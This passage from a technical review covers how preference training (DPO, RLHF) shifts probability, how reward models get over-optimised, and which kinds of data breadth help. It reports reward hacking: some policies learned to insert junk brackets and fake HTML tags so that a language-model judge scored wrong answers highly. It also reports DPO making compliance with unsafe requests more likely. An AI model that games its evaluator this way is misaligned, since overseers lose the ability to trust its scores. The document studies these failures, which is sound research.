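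Plain gradient steps from an equal start should have made the unlabelled responses less likely, not more. Each DPO step moves two labelled scores equally far in opposite directions, as in Ma and colleagues' simplified model, so the labelled scores spread out around an unchanged average. If all responses start equally likely, this can only increase the labelled responses' combined share of the probability. Something else in the setup must have caused the rise, perhaps an uneven start or an optimiser that rescales each update.

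Shared features led to a better outcome in Song and colleagues' 100-response simulation. The best response gained probability even though it appeared in no comparison, both with DPO and with reinforcement learning on a fitted reward model. The preferred responses in the data lost probability because the policy shifted it to a better response.

### Answers of a single token

A language model has far too many possible replies to track the probability of each one, unless every reply is a single token. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024), another early study, used single-token replies. It defines likelihood displacement as a fall in the average log-probability of the preferred responses even though training has reduced the loss. The displacement is benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse,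 for example because they mean the opposite.

Each of their prompts contained a statement for the model to agree or disagree with. They first trained each model to imitate the preferred tokens, then ran DPO on one randomly chosen prompt with one preferred and one rejected token. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs, and the notable tokens whose probability rose. "Variants" differ only in capital letters or a leading space.

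| Model | Preferred over rejected | Preferred token's probability | Gains with a similar meaning | Gains with a different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 96% → 27% | Variants of Yes | None listed |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 85% → 1% | A variant of No | Yes and its variants |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 99% → 77% | Variants of Yes | None listed |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 65% → 44% | Variants of No | yes, Yeah |
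| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 99% → 3% | Variants of Yes | None listed |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 98% → 39% | Variants of Sure | Maybe, No, Never |

The largest fall in a preferred token's probability, 96 percentage points, was harmless. It occurred when Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", and the notable gains went to other ways of writing "Yes". When Gemma-2B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell by only 21 points, but some of it went to "yes", the opposite answer.

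The harmful gains occurred when the preferred and rejected tokens had similar meanings. Razin and colleagues explain that DPO favours tokens whose internal vectors align with the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. Subtracting the vector for "Never" from the vector for "No" removes much of what the two share, so the remaining direction may not point towards "No". The researchers found similar results with IPO and with models that had skipped the imitation stage.

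Training on one prompt is artificial, so they also tested the role of similarity on UltraFeedback. For each response, they added up the vectors that the model computes internally as it processes the tokens. Their similarity score for a pair is

(preferred sum · rejected sum) − ‖preferred sum‖²

They then trained models on subsets of 512 comparisons that differed in score. The preferred responses' probability fell more in subsets with higher scores, and rose in the lowest-scoring subset. The edit distance between the two responses in a comparison did not predict the falls.

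The score also depends on response length. The vectors for two responses nearly always have a positive inner product, so a longer rejected response tends to raise the score. In high-scoring pairs, the rejected response was often longer than the preferred one.

### Longer replies

When replies are longer, researchers can track the probability of only some of them. Cho and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, on 1% of UltraFeedback, or about 640 comparisons, for 100 passes. Under DPO, the preferred and rejected responses both became less likely. Cho and colleagues infer that probability moved to responses outside the data, but they didn't identify which ones became more likely. The training was also extreme, with a learning rate at least 50 times as high as in their main experiments, which lasted no more than three passes.

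Jian and colleagues tracked an unlabelled response that they expected to gain probability. They asked Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct for 11 × 12 and sampled 500 answers. They used the five most likely correct answers as the preferred set and five incorrect ones as the rejected set. They left the model's most likely answer out of both sets. That answer must have been wrong, since a correct one would have been in the preferred set.

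DPO made the preferred answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely, as intended, but it also made the omitted answer more likely. This fits the paper's theorem that freed probability can go to whatever was already likely under the model. The experiment used only one prompt, though, and the researchers chose which answer to leave out.

*Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, May 2026) measured the log-probabilities of several kinds of response in the same run. Pythia-410M was trained on 5,000 comparisons from Anthropic-HH, a dataset of human judgements of assistant replies. DPO changed the log-probabilities as follows.

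| Response | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|
| Preferred | −11.90 |
| Rejected | −26.35 |
| Unrelated to the comparison | −27.55 |
| The model's own most likely output | +5.85 |

The preferred responses became about 150,000 times less likely, while the model's most likely output became about 350 times more likely. The unrelated responses fell even further in probability than the rejected ones, so responses did not become more likely just by being outside the labelled pair. Probability shifted to what the model already favoured, as in Jian and colleagues' test. Both experiments used models with at most half a billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently.

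Mouiche and Bahi blame continued pressure on rejected responses that are already very unlikely. Their method weakens that pressure, which made preferred responses slightly more likely, by 1.2 to 1.3 log units, while unrelated responses lost only 1.4 to 3.9 units. The gap between preferred and rejected responses widened by about 8.5 to 8.9 units, compared with 14.45 under DPO.

The choice of loss also mattered. The preferred responses fell by only 0.95 units with IPO and rose by 1.03 with Cal-DPO, which pulls the implicit rewards towards fixed targets. Extending the supervised training before DPO did not help, and the preferred responses still fell by 12.20.

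### Why falling probabilities need not mean harm

A long labelled reply starts with almost none of the total probability. If a 100-token reply is one of 10³⁰ equally likely versions, reducing its probability to zero frees only 10⁻³⁰ for the others.

The fall in combined probability that Cho and colleagues measured is therefore not direct evidence of a large shift. It would matter if many similar replies also became less likely. Cho and colleagues say this is likely but don't measure it. The single-token experiments avoid this problem because the preferred token often started with nearly all the probability.

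Log-probabilities for whole replies can also make a modest change look enormous. A fall of 11.90 makes a 100-token reply about 150,000 times less likely, but this is equivalent to making each token about 11% less likely. Small changes throughout a reply can still matter, but the model may be giving equally good answers in other words, so the fall doesn't mean that it has almost stopped giving answers of that kind.

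A model can assign high probability to the preferred responses and still give bad answers. In Cho and colleagues' 100-pass experiment, DPO with an added imitation loss pushed the probability of the preferred responses towards 100%. When asked to solve X² + 3 = 12, that model produced a string of meaningless fractions. The model trained with DPO alone kept repeating one step of the working, but the starting model's answer also ended in repetition, so DPO may not have caused the problem.

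Cho and colleagues found that a normal amount of DPO training raised the model's average score on IFEval, an instruction-following benchmark, from 23.03 to 25.25. Adding the imitation loss raised it by another 0.7 points but lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, by 0.5 points. They ran each configuration once, so differences this small could be due to chance. The likelihood measurements come from the much longer experiment, so these scores can't show how closely likelihood and quality are related.

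### What the trained models wrote

Razin and colleagues' experiment on refusals provides the clearest evidence of harm. They tried to make two chat models better at refusing unsafe requests. For each unsafe prompt in SORRY-Bench, they sampled two replies from the model and labelled a refusal as better than a reply that complied. If both replies refused or both complied, a reward model chose between them.

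After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT, with similar drops on held-out prompts. The refusal rate fell because the preferred refusals became less likely, a change the researchers also measured. The replies that became more likely included some that complied with unsafe requests.

For more than 70% of the prompts, both sampled replies were refusals, much like the comparison of "No" with "Never". Training only on pairs of refusals lowered the refusal rate, and so did training only on pairs of compliant replies. Sampling replies from the reference policy, the model being trained, was therefore not enough to make the data safe to use. Most comparisons contained little information about whether to refuse.

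Razin and colleagues prevented the failure by keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores, after which DPO raised the refusal rate. Adding an imitation term to the loss also prevented the failure, but raised refusals less. DPO also worked on a separate set of human-labelled replies from a varied group of models. Those replies differed from the original data in both source and labels, so variety alone may not explain the result.

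The harm may be specific to this kind of task. Razin and colleagues note that DPO often improves general instruction following, which suggests that likelihood displacement is often benign there. They leave open where the probability goes in that setting.

Xu and colleagues examined outputs on SafeRLHF, a dataset whose comparisons are labeled separately for safety and helpfulness. They started from a Llama-2-7B model trained on a different dataset, Alpaca, and scored its replies with separate evaluation models. They suspected that DPO would suffer because the starting model's outputs differed from the responses in the comparisons.

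| Training | Safe replies |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 41.6% |
| DPO | 55.4% |
| DPO after extra supervised training on SafeRLHF's safe replies | 71.8% |
| As above, without pairs of two unsafe replies | 80.8% |
| As above, also without pairs of two safe replies | 95.8% |
| Iterative DPO, first round | 86.7% |
| Iterative DPO, second round | 99.7% |

The extra supervised training brought the model closer to the data but also taught it safe replies directly, so the gain of 16.4 percentage points could have come from either effect. Iterative DPO is a better test of the mismatch, because each round updated the reference policy and used fresh replies from the model, labelled by a learned reward model. The high safety rate of iterative DPO supports Xu and colleagues' explanation, although the reward model's labels may also have helped.

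Removing the pairs of two safe replies made the model safer but lowered its helpfulness score from 2.46 to −2.86, because those pairs had taught it which safe answer was more useful. Iterative DPO was also much less helpful than reinforcement learning, scoring −3.27 after two rounds compared with 1.69.

Xu and colleagues used DPO to train CodeLlama-34B on pairs of correct and incorrect programs from CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. Before DPO, the model solved 15.2% of the test problems when allowed to submit ten programs chosen from 1,000 attempts. Afterwards it solved none, and many of its outputs were meaningless code. Xu and colleagues didn't track where the probability went in either experiment, so the poor outputs can't be linked to a measured shift in probability.

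Mouiche and Bahi compared replies as well as probabilities. They report that judges consistently favoured models trained with their method over those trained without it, across 32 combinations of judge, model, loss and version of the method. This suggests that limiting the concentration of probability improves the replies. However, the method also keeps the training signal from preferred responses strong for longer, which could account for some of the benefit.

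Song and colleagues also tested HyPO, their version of DPO with a KL penalty on the policy's own samples. They trained Pythia models on Stiennon and colleagues' comparisons of summaries, and GPT-4 judged the models' outputs on 600 validation examples. The figures are averages over three training runs.

| Model size | Method | Drift from the reference policy | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 44.9 nats | 42.2% |
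| 1.4 billion parameters | HyPO | 27.1 nats | 46.4% |
| 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 69.0 nats | 44.4% |
| 2.8 billion parameters | HyPO | 49.0 nats | 50.5% |

The drift figures come from the policy's own summaries rather than the labelled ones, so they are better evidence of a change in what the model writes. The summaries have at most 53 tokens, so a drift of 44.9 nats is at least about 0.85 nats per token. Drift isn't necessarily harmful, since the larger model trained with HyPO drifted further than the smaller one trained with DPO but had a higher win rate.

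At each model size, HyPO drifted less and won more often. Both methods used the same comparisons, so the improvement didn't come from broader preference data. The evidence is weaker for the smaller model, where the win rates differ by 4.3 percentage points, less than twice the standard deviation between runs (about 2.5 points for each method). For the larger model, they differ by 6.1 points, and the standard deviations are 0.4 and 1.9.

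The chat results are mixed. Song and colleagues trained the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares replies after adjusting for length, DPO raised the win rate from 26.0% to 28.4%, and HyPO raised it to 30.7%. On MT-Bench, which includes follow-up questions, DPO lowered the average score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09. HyPO also penalised long replies in this experiment, so the KL penalty may not explain the whole difference. One pass through the data took 18 hours with HyPO and 3 hours with DPO, because HyPO generates new replies throughout training.

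## Over-optimisation with more data and without a penalty

HyPO improved on DPO by adding a penalty while keeping the comparisons the same. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran an early version of the opposite experiment at OpenAI, adding comparisons without a penalty. Later studies still use their method.

### Gold rewards and the over-optimisation curve

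Observing over-optimisation requires measuring true quality many times during training, which is expensive with human judges. Gao and colleagues instead used a gold reward model, the 6-billion-parameter model from InstructGPT. They took pairs of the policy's own responses to a broad range of instructions and always labelled the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They kept 10,000 of the 100,000 comparisons for testing and used the rest to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against a small model and tracked the gold score.

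They optimised using best-of-N and PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Best-of-N draws N responses and keeps the one the small model scores highest. Its KL divergence from the starting policy is log N − (N − 1)/N, or about 6 nats for N = 1,000. They set the KL penalty to zero in every PPO run except those testing the penalty, so their main results are for unpenalised policies.

With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fit the gold score well:

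- Best-of-N: d·(a − b·d)
- Reinforcement learning: d·(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods. Roughly, a sets how fast quality improves at first, and b sets how fast the reward model's errors offset that improvement. For reinforcement learning, the peak comes at d = exp(a/b − 1). With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.4, the gold score peaks at 1.8 after 20 nats of drift. Lowering b to 0.35 moves the peak to 41 nats and raises it to 2.2, so a slightly more robust reward model can allow much more drift before the gold score starts to fall.

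The reinforcement-learning formula also works for methods with no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted it to the win rates of direct preference methods, as judged by GPT-4. The formula had half the error of a quadratic curve.

A gold score is only a stand-in for human preference. One of Gao and colleagues' prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 responses, a 12-million-parameter reward model scored "A sponge" highest, and its gold score was 0.48. The highest-scoring of 1,000 responses was about a tornado and had a gold score of −0.34. The highest-scoring of 30,000 was about a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55, which was higher than the correct answer's.

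### What more comparisons changed

Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons while keeping the reward model at 12 million parameters. More data led to higher gold scores and less over-optimisation, both with best-of-N and with unpenalised reinforcement learning. However, a and b changed less regularly with the amount of data than with the size of the reward model.

Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing, which gives a loss of log 2, or 0.693. Repeating the same comparisons didn't help. The average results near the threshold were as follows.

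| Training data | Loss on held-out comparisons |
|---|---|
| 2,000 comparisons, one pass | 0.686 |
| 2,000 comparisons, four passes | 0.684 |
| 8,000 comparisons, one pass | 0.655 |

The last two reward models had the same amount of training, so the improvement came from new comparisons. Those comparisons also included new responses, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more labels from the effect of more varied responses.

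The shape of the curve offers a clue. Suppose the learned reward is the gold reward plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution. Optimisation then selects partly for noise, so each extra point of learned reward brings only

Var(gold)/(Var(gold) + Var(noise))

points of gold reward. If the variances are equal, half of every apparent gain is real. But the gold score never falls, however hard the policy optimises.

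The observed fall therefore needs another explanation. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute it to responses outside the reward model's training distribution, such as answers longer than any in the training data. If they are right, more labels on familiar kinds of response would reduce the noise, but preventing the fall would require comparisons that include unfamiliar kinds. Noise with a less regular distribution could also cause a fall, so the curve alone isn't proof that narrow data was responsible.

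A developer can reach unfamiliar responses by collecting new comparisons as the policy changes. Under Gao and colleagues' formula, retraining the reward model k times at equal distances along the way would add b·d·log k to the gold reward. In the example with b = 0.4, four rounds would raise the gold reward at 20 nats from 1.8 to 4.3. This assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances from each round can be added together. Gao and colleagues didn't test the prediction.

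### The penalty as early stopping

When Gao and colleagues added a KL penalty, the policy earned a higher learned reward at a given KL divergence, but its gold reward did not measurably increase. A penalised policy was therefore no better than an unpenalised one stopped at the same divergence, and the penalty helped only by limiting how far the policy drifted.

A developer could do the same without a penalty by stopping training when true quality peaks, but they would need some measure of true quality to tell when it has peaked. More data would delay the peak.

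Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be sensitive to the training settings. PPO also discourages each update from moving the policy far from a recent version of itself. This slows the policy's drift from the starting model but doesn't limit how far it can eventually drift, so even their runs at β = 0 were somewhat restrained.

### A limit on what comparisons can buy

The missing pattern for dataset size is the subject of Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, published in September. For M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, they conclude that the attainable gain in true reward grows roughly as

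√min(log M, K)

The smaller of log M and K sets the limit, so increasing only the drift or only the data eventually stops raising it.

The proof uses a simplified setting with a fixed set of possible responses. Each response has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each response is a suitable answer to a given prompt with probability p, independently of the others. The starting policy is independent of the rewards, so its average true reward is μ. A trained policy depends on the labels, and its gain is its average true reward minus μ.

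The first half of the upper bound concerns drift. For any function f, the average of f under the trained policy is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under the starting policy. Aouad and colleagues apply this inequality to f = t·(reward − μ), where t is any positive number. Under the starting policy, the reward has a normal distribution, so the logarithm is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

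gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2K)/σ, which gives

gain ≤ σ√(2K)

With a budget of 8 nats, no policy can gain more than 4 standard deviations, however good its information.

The second half concerns data, and has three steps:

1. M comparisons contain at most 2M different responses. The rewards are independent, so the labels say nothing about any other response. Its expected reward is still μ, and choosing it adds nothing to the expected gain.
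2. The gain must therefore come from labelled responses that suit the prompt. There are at most 2pM of these on average. Even a policy that knew their exact rewards could do no better than choose the best of them.
3. The best of n independent draws from a normal distribution exceeds the mean by at most about σ√(2 log n). Allowing for prompts with no suitable labelled response, the exact bound is

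gain ≤ σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM))

Both limits apply, so the smaller one counts. Neither depends on how the developer trains the reward model, and noisy labels don't change them.

To show that a policy can come close to the limit, Aouad and colleagues use all the comparisons on about √(2M) responses, comparing every pair. With 300,000 comparisons, this ranks 774 responses. The policy then picks the highest-ranked suitable response from a random subset, whose size depends on the KL budget. When M and K are large, the gain is within a factor of about √2 of the upper bound. This guarantee therefore relies on a dataset that covers few responses, each compared hundreds of times.

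In this world, optimising without a penalty does not make the true reward fall. The reward model in the proof scores each response by its expected true reward given all the labels, so an unlabelled response gets the average score, μ. Every policy's expected score then equals its expected true reward. Removing the limit on K lets the policy use everything in the data, and the true reward levels off.

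An ordinary reward model doesn't have this property. In the forum-post example, nothing made the model give the rare summary C an average score, and it gave C the highest score. Aouad and colleagues' advice to let the KL budget grow in line with log M is therefore useful for real reward models, although in their theory exceeding the budget does no harm.

### Testing the limit

Aouad and colleagues used Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, which has 70 billion parameters, as the gold reward model. They took 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations and sampled 600 responses to each from Qwen3-4B-Instruct. They split these into pairs, which gave 300 comparisons per prompt. They trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons.

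They enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, from two in the smallest version to 1,000 in the largest. The experiment therefore tests broader prompts as well as more comparisons. One model wrote all the responses, so the variety of response sources stayed the same.

For testing, they sampled 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. They applied best-of-N with N up to 8,192 and recorded the highest average gold score. They also reweighted the 8,192 responses using the formula for the optimal KL-penalised policy. In each setting, they fitted a curve of the form c₀ + c₁·f(M) to the peak scores of ten reward models, and compared four choices of f. The table gives R², the share of the variation that each curve explains.

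| Reward model | Labels | Method | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Noiseless | Best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion | Noisy | Best-of-N | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion | Noisy | Best-of-N | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4 billion | Noiseless | Reweighting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. The evidence for √log M over log M is weaker. With noiseless labels, √log M fits significantly better for the two larger reward models, but the two curves fit almost equally well for the smallest. With noisy labels, log M fits slightly better.

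Either way, returns diminish quickly. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies the data by 500 but raises √log M by only about 40%, from 2.53 to 3.55. Raising it another 40% would take about 60 billion comparisons. The KL budget that the data supports also grows slowly, since multiplying M by 500 adds only log 500, or 6.2 nats.

The measured gain needn't have risen by exactly 40%, because the constant c₀ can take any value. The theory also allows faster growth when prompts share few suitable responses. If p is 1%, the upper bound rises by 84% over the same range, from 2.3σ to 4.2σ.

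The good fit doesn't confirm the reasoning behind the formula. The theory assumes that labels are informative only about the responses they compare, but the test prompts were new, so the reward models had to generalise to unseen responses. Each training response also appeared in only one pair. Under the theory's assumptions, winning one noiseless comparison raises a response's expected reward by 0.56σ, and adding more disjoint pairs could not raise any response above that. The steady improvement with more data therefore probably came from shared features, which the theory leaves out.

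Some of the improvement may also have come from longer training. Each update used 600 comparisons and training made a single pass, so the reward model received one update with the smallest dataset and 500 with the largest. Gao and colleagues tested repeated comparisons, and their results suggest that new data matters more than extra updates, but they used different models.

Aouad and colleagues never trained a policy, which is the main limitation of their experiment as evidence about an unpenalised one. Best-of-8,192 sampling has a KL divergence of about 8 nats from the reference model and can't make any response more than 8,192 times as likely as it is under that model. The reference model also wrote the labelled responses, so the test was bound to stay close to the data. A response that the reference model produces once in a million draws has less than a 1% chance of being among the 8,192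 candidates for a prompt. Reinforcement learning can make such a response common, and the experiment can't show how many comparisons would prevent that.

### Training with the penalty removed

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained policies without a KL penalty. They used three sizes of Qwen2.5 and general instructions from AlpacaFarm. For each size, they sampled pairs of responses from the starting model, had GPT-4.1 Nano label them, and trained a reward model of the same size as the policy. GPT-4.1 Nano also judged the final policies against reference answers.

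| | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 86,016 | 86,016 | 43,008 |
| Starting model's win rate | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| After training with no penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| With a KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| With gradient regularisation, no KL penalty | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Without a KL penalty, the policy gained nothing at the smallest size and about 1 percentage point at the middle size. At the largest size, it gained 18 points, about two-thirds of the improvement with the penalty, even though its reward model had seen half as many comparisons. The number of comparisons therefore didn't determine whether training without a penalty worked. The policy and the reward model grew together, so the size of either could explain the larger gain.

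The reward model's accuracy probably played a part. Ackermann and colleagues first tried 43,008 comparisons with the two smaller models, but the reward models were too inaccurate to use, so they doubled the data. They also ran the whole process two more times at the middle size, and the reward models differed in accuracy. Gradient regularisation had its clearest advantage over a KL penalty when the reward model was weak. They report this pattern only for the regularised policies, so it is indirect evidence that an unpenalised policy needs an accurate reward model.

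These results seem to conflict with Gao and colleagues' finding that a KL penalty is equivalent to early stopping. Ackermann and colleagues stopped every run early, based on its win rate in training, yet the penalty still helped at all three sizes. The algorithms may explain the difference. Gao and colleagues used PPO, which restrains each update, whereas Ackermann and colleagues' algorithm made one update per batch of responses with no such restraint. Tuning may also have favoured the penalty, because Ackermann and colleagues searched for the best KL weight at each size and the unpenalised runs had no equivalent setting.

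Gradient regularisation's success shows that a policy can be trained without a KL penalty if something else restrains it. The method penalises the squared length of the policy gradient, which measures how steeply the average learned reward changes with the policy's parameters. This steers training away from sharp peaks, where a small change to the policy would lose a lot of reward. If true quality changes gradually between similar responses, a reward model that scores two similar responses very differently must be wrong about the difference, so sharp peaks are likely to be errors in the learned reward.

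The supporting proof assumes that responses vary continuously, but text is discrete. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that a reward model can also be wrong over a wide, flat region. A consistent bias among annotators, such as a preference for padded responses, could create such a region.

They also tested reference resets, which keep the KL penalty but periodically replace the reference policy with the current one. In principle, this only postpones the problem, because the optimal policy after i rounds at a penalty of β is the same as after one round at β/i. In the forum-post example, four rounds at β = 1 would produce the policy for β = 0.25, which nearly always writes the worthless summary.

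Resets worked much better than a weaker penalty for one model but not for another. On Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation task, judged by a gold reward model, they raised the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model from 62.2% to 78.1%. They made almost no difference for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model (82.0% compared with 82.5%). Ackermann and colleagues attribute the benefit to the path training takes, because towards the end of each round the gradient shrinks and the reward model becomes more accurate on the policy's responses.

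A different safeguard ignores scores that a small change in the reward model would overturn. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sample several responses to a prompt and reinforce those that score above the group's average. For each response, they calculate

Δ = |score − average score| / ‖features − average features‖

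which is the smallest change in the reward model's final weights that would move the response to the other side of the average. They then multiply its influence on training by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε sets the degree of caution. Suppose two responses both score 0.5 above average, but one is at a distance of 1 from the average features and the other at a distance of 5. At ε = 0.05, the first keeps 90% of its influence and the second only 50%.

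The formula treats every direction in feature space as equally uncertain. Zhu and colleagues' measure of feature coverage instead assigns less uncertainty to directions along which people have compared many responses. Ono and colleagues deliberately leave out the preference data because developers often don't have the training data for the reward models they use. But without this data, the safeguard can't distinguish a difference that the comparisons cover well from one that no annotator judged.

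None of these experiments varies only the breadth of the data while training a policy without a penalty (β = 0). Gao and colleagues' sweep comes closest, but it adds comparisons from a single source. Aouad and colleagues broaden the prompts but don't train a policy, and Ackermann and colleagues remove the penalty without testing broader data.

### Rewards that a program can check

As Lambert noted, developers often drop the KL penalty when a program can check the answer. Ackermann and colleagues add GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 to his examples, though Kimi K2's developers kept the penalty. A program that checks answers applies the same rule to every response, however unusual, so it doesn't depend on preference data that covers similar responses.

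Ackermann and colleagues show how much this matters by training on the same school math problems, GSM8K, with two kinds of reward. In one version a program checked the answer, and in the other a 1.5-billion-parameter language model judged it against the correct solution. Both versions also rewarded correct formatting. The table shows accuracy on test problems.

| Reward | Policy size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
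|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Program | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Language model | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Language model | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

With the program, removing the penalty raised the smaller policy's accuracy by 8 points and made little difference to the larger one. With the language model as judge, the larger unpenalised policy's accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. In the runs with this judge, policies learned to add unnecessary brackets and invented HTML tags, which led the judge to give high scores to wrong answers. The researchers didn't tune the KL weight for these tasks and trained the larger policies only once, but a fall this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

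The results with the judge are more relevant to preference data than those with the program, because the judge was learned and the policy could mislead it with unfamiliar responses. But the judge wasn't a reward model trained on human comparisons, so the experiment doesn't measure how such a model would have performed.

Training can also go wrong when a program computes the reward, if that reward measures the wrong thing. On GSM8K, a response could earn up to 2 points for correctness and up to 3 for formatting. Without regularisation, the smaller policy optimised more for formatting and was less accurate than with gradient regularisation. On MATH, a harder set of problems, an unregularised 1.5-billion-parameter policy's accuracy on the hardest group of questions rose from 11.7% to 15.2% in the first 250 steps, then fell to 14.3% by step 1,000. Between steps 250 and 1,000, its accuracy on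 the easiest group rose from 87.0% to 87.9%. Because there are no preference labels to broaden, the developer would have to fix such problems by changing the reward rule or the training method.

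## Which kinds of breadth help, and the errors they leave

A developer who can pay for a fixed number of comparisons has to decide what to vary among them. There are at least five ways to broaden a dataset, and they cover different parts of the response space.

| Use of the budget | What it covers | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| More prompts | Typical responses to more kinds of request | Responses that the source rarely produces |
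| More responses per prompt | Less common responses to the same request | Requests outside the sample |
| Several source models | Styles and mistakes that one model lacks | Habits that the policy develops in training |
| Deliberately poor responses | Known kinds of failure | Failures that nobody anticipated |
| Fresh responses from the policy | Whatever the policy produces now | Whatever it produces later |

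### Prompts, sources and quality

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, compared using more prompts with using more responses per prompt. They collected comparisons in four rounds and trained reward models on equal-sized samples from all the rounds. One version allowed a prompt to recur with different responses, and the other used each prompt once. Using each prompt once worked slightly better when the policy was 100 to 250 nats from its starting point. The two samples may not have differed much, though. If the first version drew a quarter of the comparisons at random from each of four rounds on the same 1,000 prompts, it would include about 680 of those prompts.

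Having several responses to one prompt also allows more comparisons per prompt. Six comparisons can cover every pair among four responses to one prompt, or one pair of responses to each of six prompts. Comparing every pair puts all four responses on one scale without relying on shared features.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) is a dataset of human preferences in which the two responses in each pair come from different models and three to five people label each pair. It is an example of using two sources in practice, but it isn't evidence that two work better than one at equal dataset size. Mixing sources can introduce a misleading pattern. If the better model uses more headings, the preferred response will usually have more headings, whether or not people like them.

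The best evidence on poor responses comes from Pan and colleagues, who used a reward model to rank five responses to each prompt. They then ran DPO on the same UltraFeedback prompts with different pairings of these responses. The starting model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 12.7%.

| Preferred response | Rejected response | Win rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 36.5% |
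| Best | Low | 34.5% |
| Best | Medium | 34.2% |
| Best | High | 33.6% |
| High | Worst | 30.9% |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7% |
| Low | Worst | 25.8% |

Changing the rejected response moved the win rate by at most 2.9 percentage points, while changing the preferred one moved it by 10.7. In a separate test, the preferred responses stayed the same, and widening the quality gap by choosing worse rejected ones added only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

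Pan and colleagues' formula for DPO's optimum suggests that poor responses would matter more if they included examples of a known exploit. Suppose padded summaries make up 0.2% of preferred responses and 0.1% of rejected ones. The ratio of these shares is 2, so at β = 0.1 DPO multiplies the probability of padded summaries by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, before rescaling. If the developer adds padded summaries until they make up 2% of the rejected responses, the ratio falls to 0.1 and the multiplier to 10⁻¹⁰. Pan and colleagues' experiment doesn't show how much adding such examples would help, because its worst responses were ordinary model outputs.

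They also mixed in rejected responses sampled from the model they were training. With good preferred responses, a 10% share of this data raised the win rate from 34.5% to 39.4%. With poor ones, the win rate rose only from 25.8% to 27.7%. A 20% share did no better in either case, and with good preferred responses it lowered the score on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, by about 2 points.

### Does coverage explain why online training wins?

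Online methods train on responses the current policy has just produced, while offline methods use a fixed dataset. Online training usually works better, possibly because it covers more responses. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, tested this explanation on summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and chatbot comparisons.

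An 11-billion-parameter preference model served as the gold standard and relabeled each dataset. In offline training, a 770-million-parameter policy was trained directly on those labels. In online training, a preference model of the same size was trained on the labels and then used to compare new pairs of responses from the policy. Both methods used the IPO loss. At a given KL divergence from the starting model, the online policy generally had a higher win rate, and its peak win rate was higher on every task.

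To test whether coverage explained the advantage of online training, Tang and colleagues saved everything an online run had generated, about 128,000 comparisons over 4,000 updates, then shuffled the comparisons and used them for offline training. Only the order differed from the online run, since the prompts, responses and labels were the same. If coverage explained the advantage, training on this dataset should have closed the gap.

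Overall, it improved little on ordinary offline training. Tang and colleagues concluded that coverage alone doesn't explain why online training performs better. Light shuffling did no harm, but heavier shuffling made performance much worse, so the data needed to roughly track the policy as it changed.

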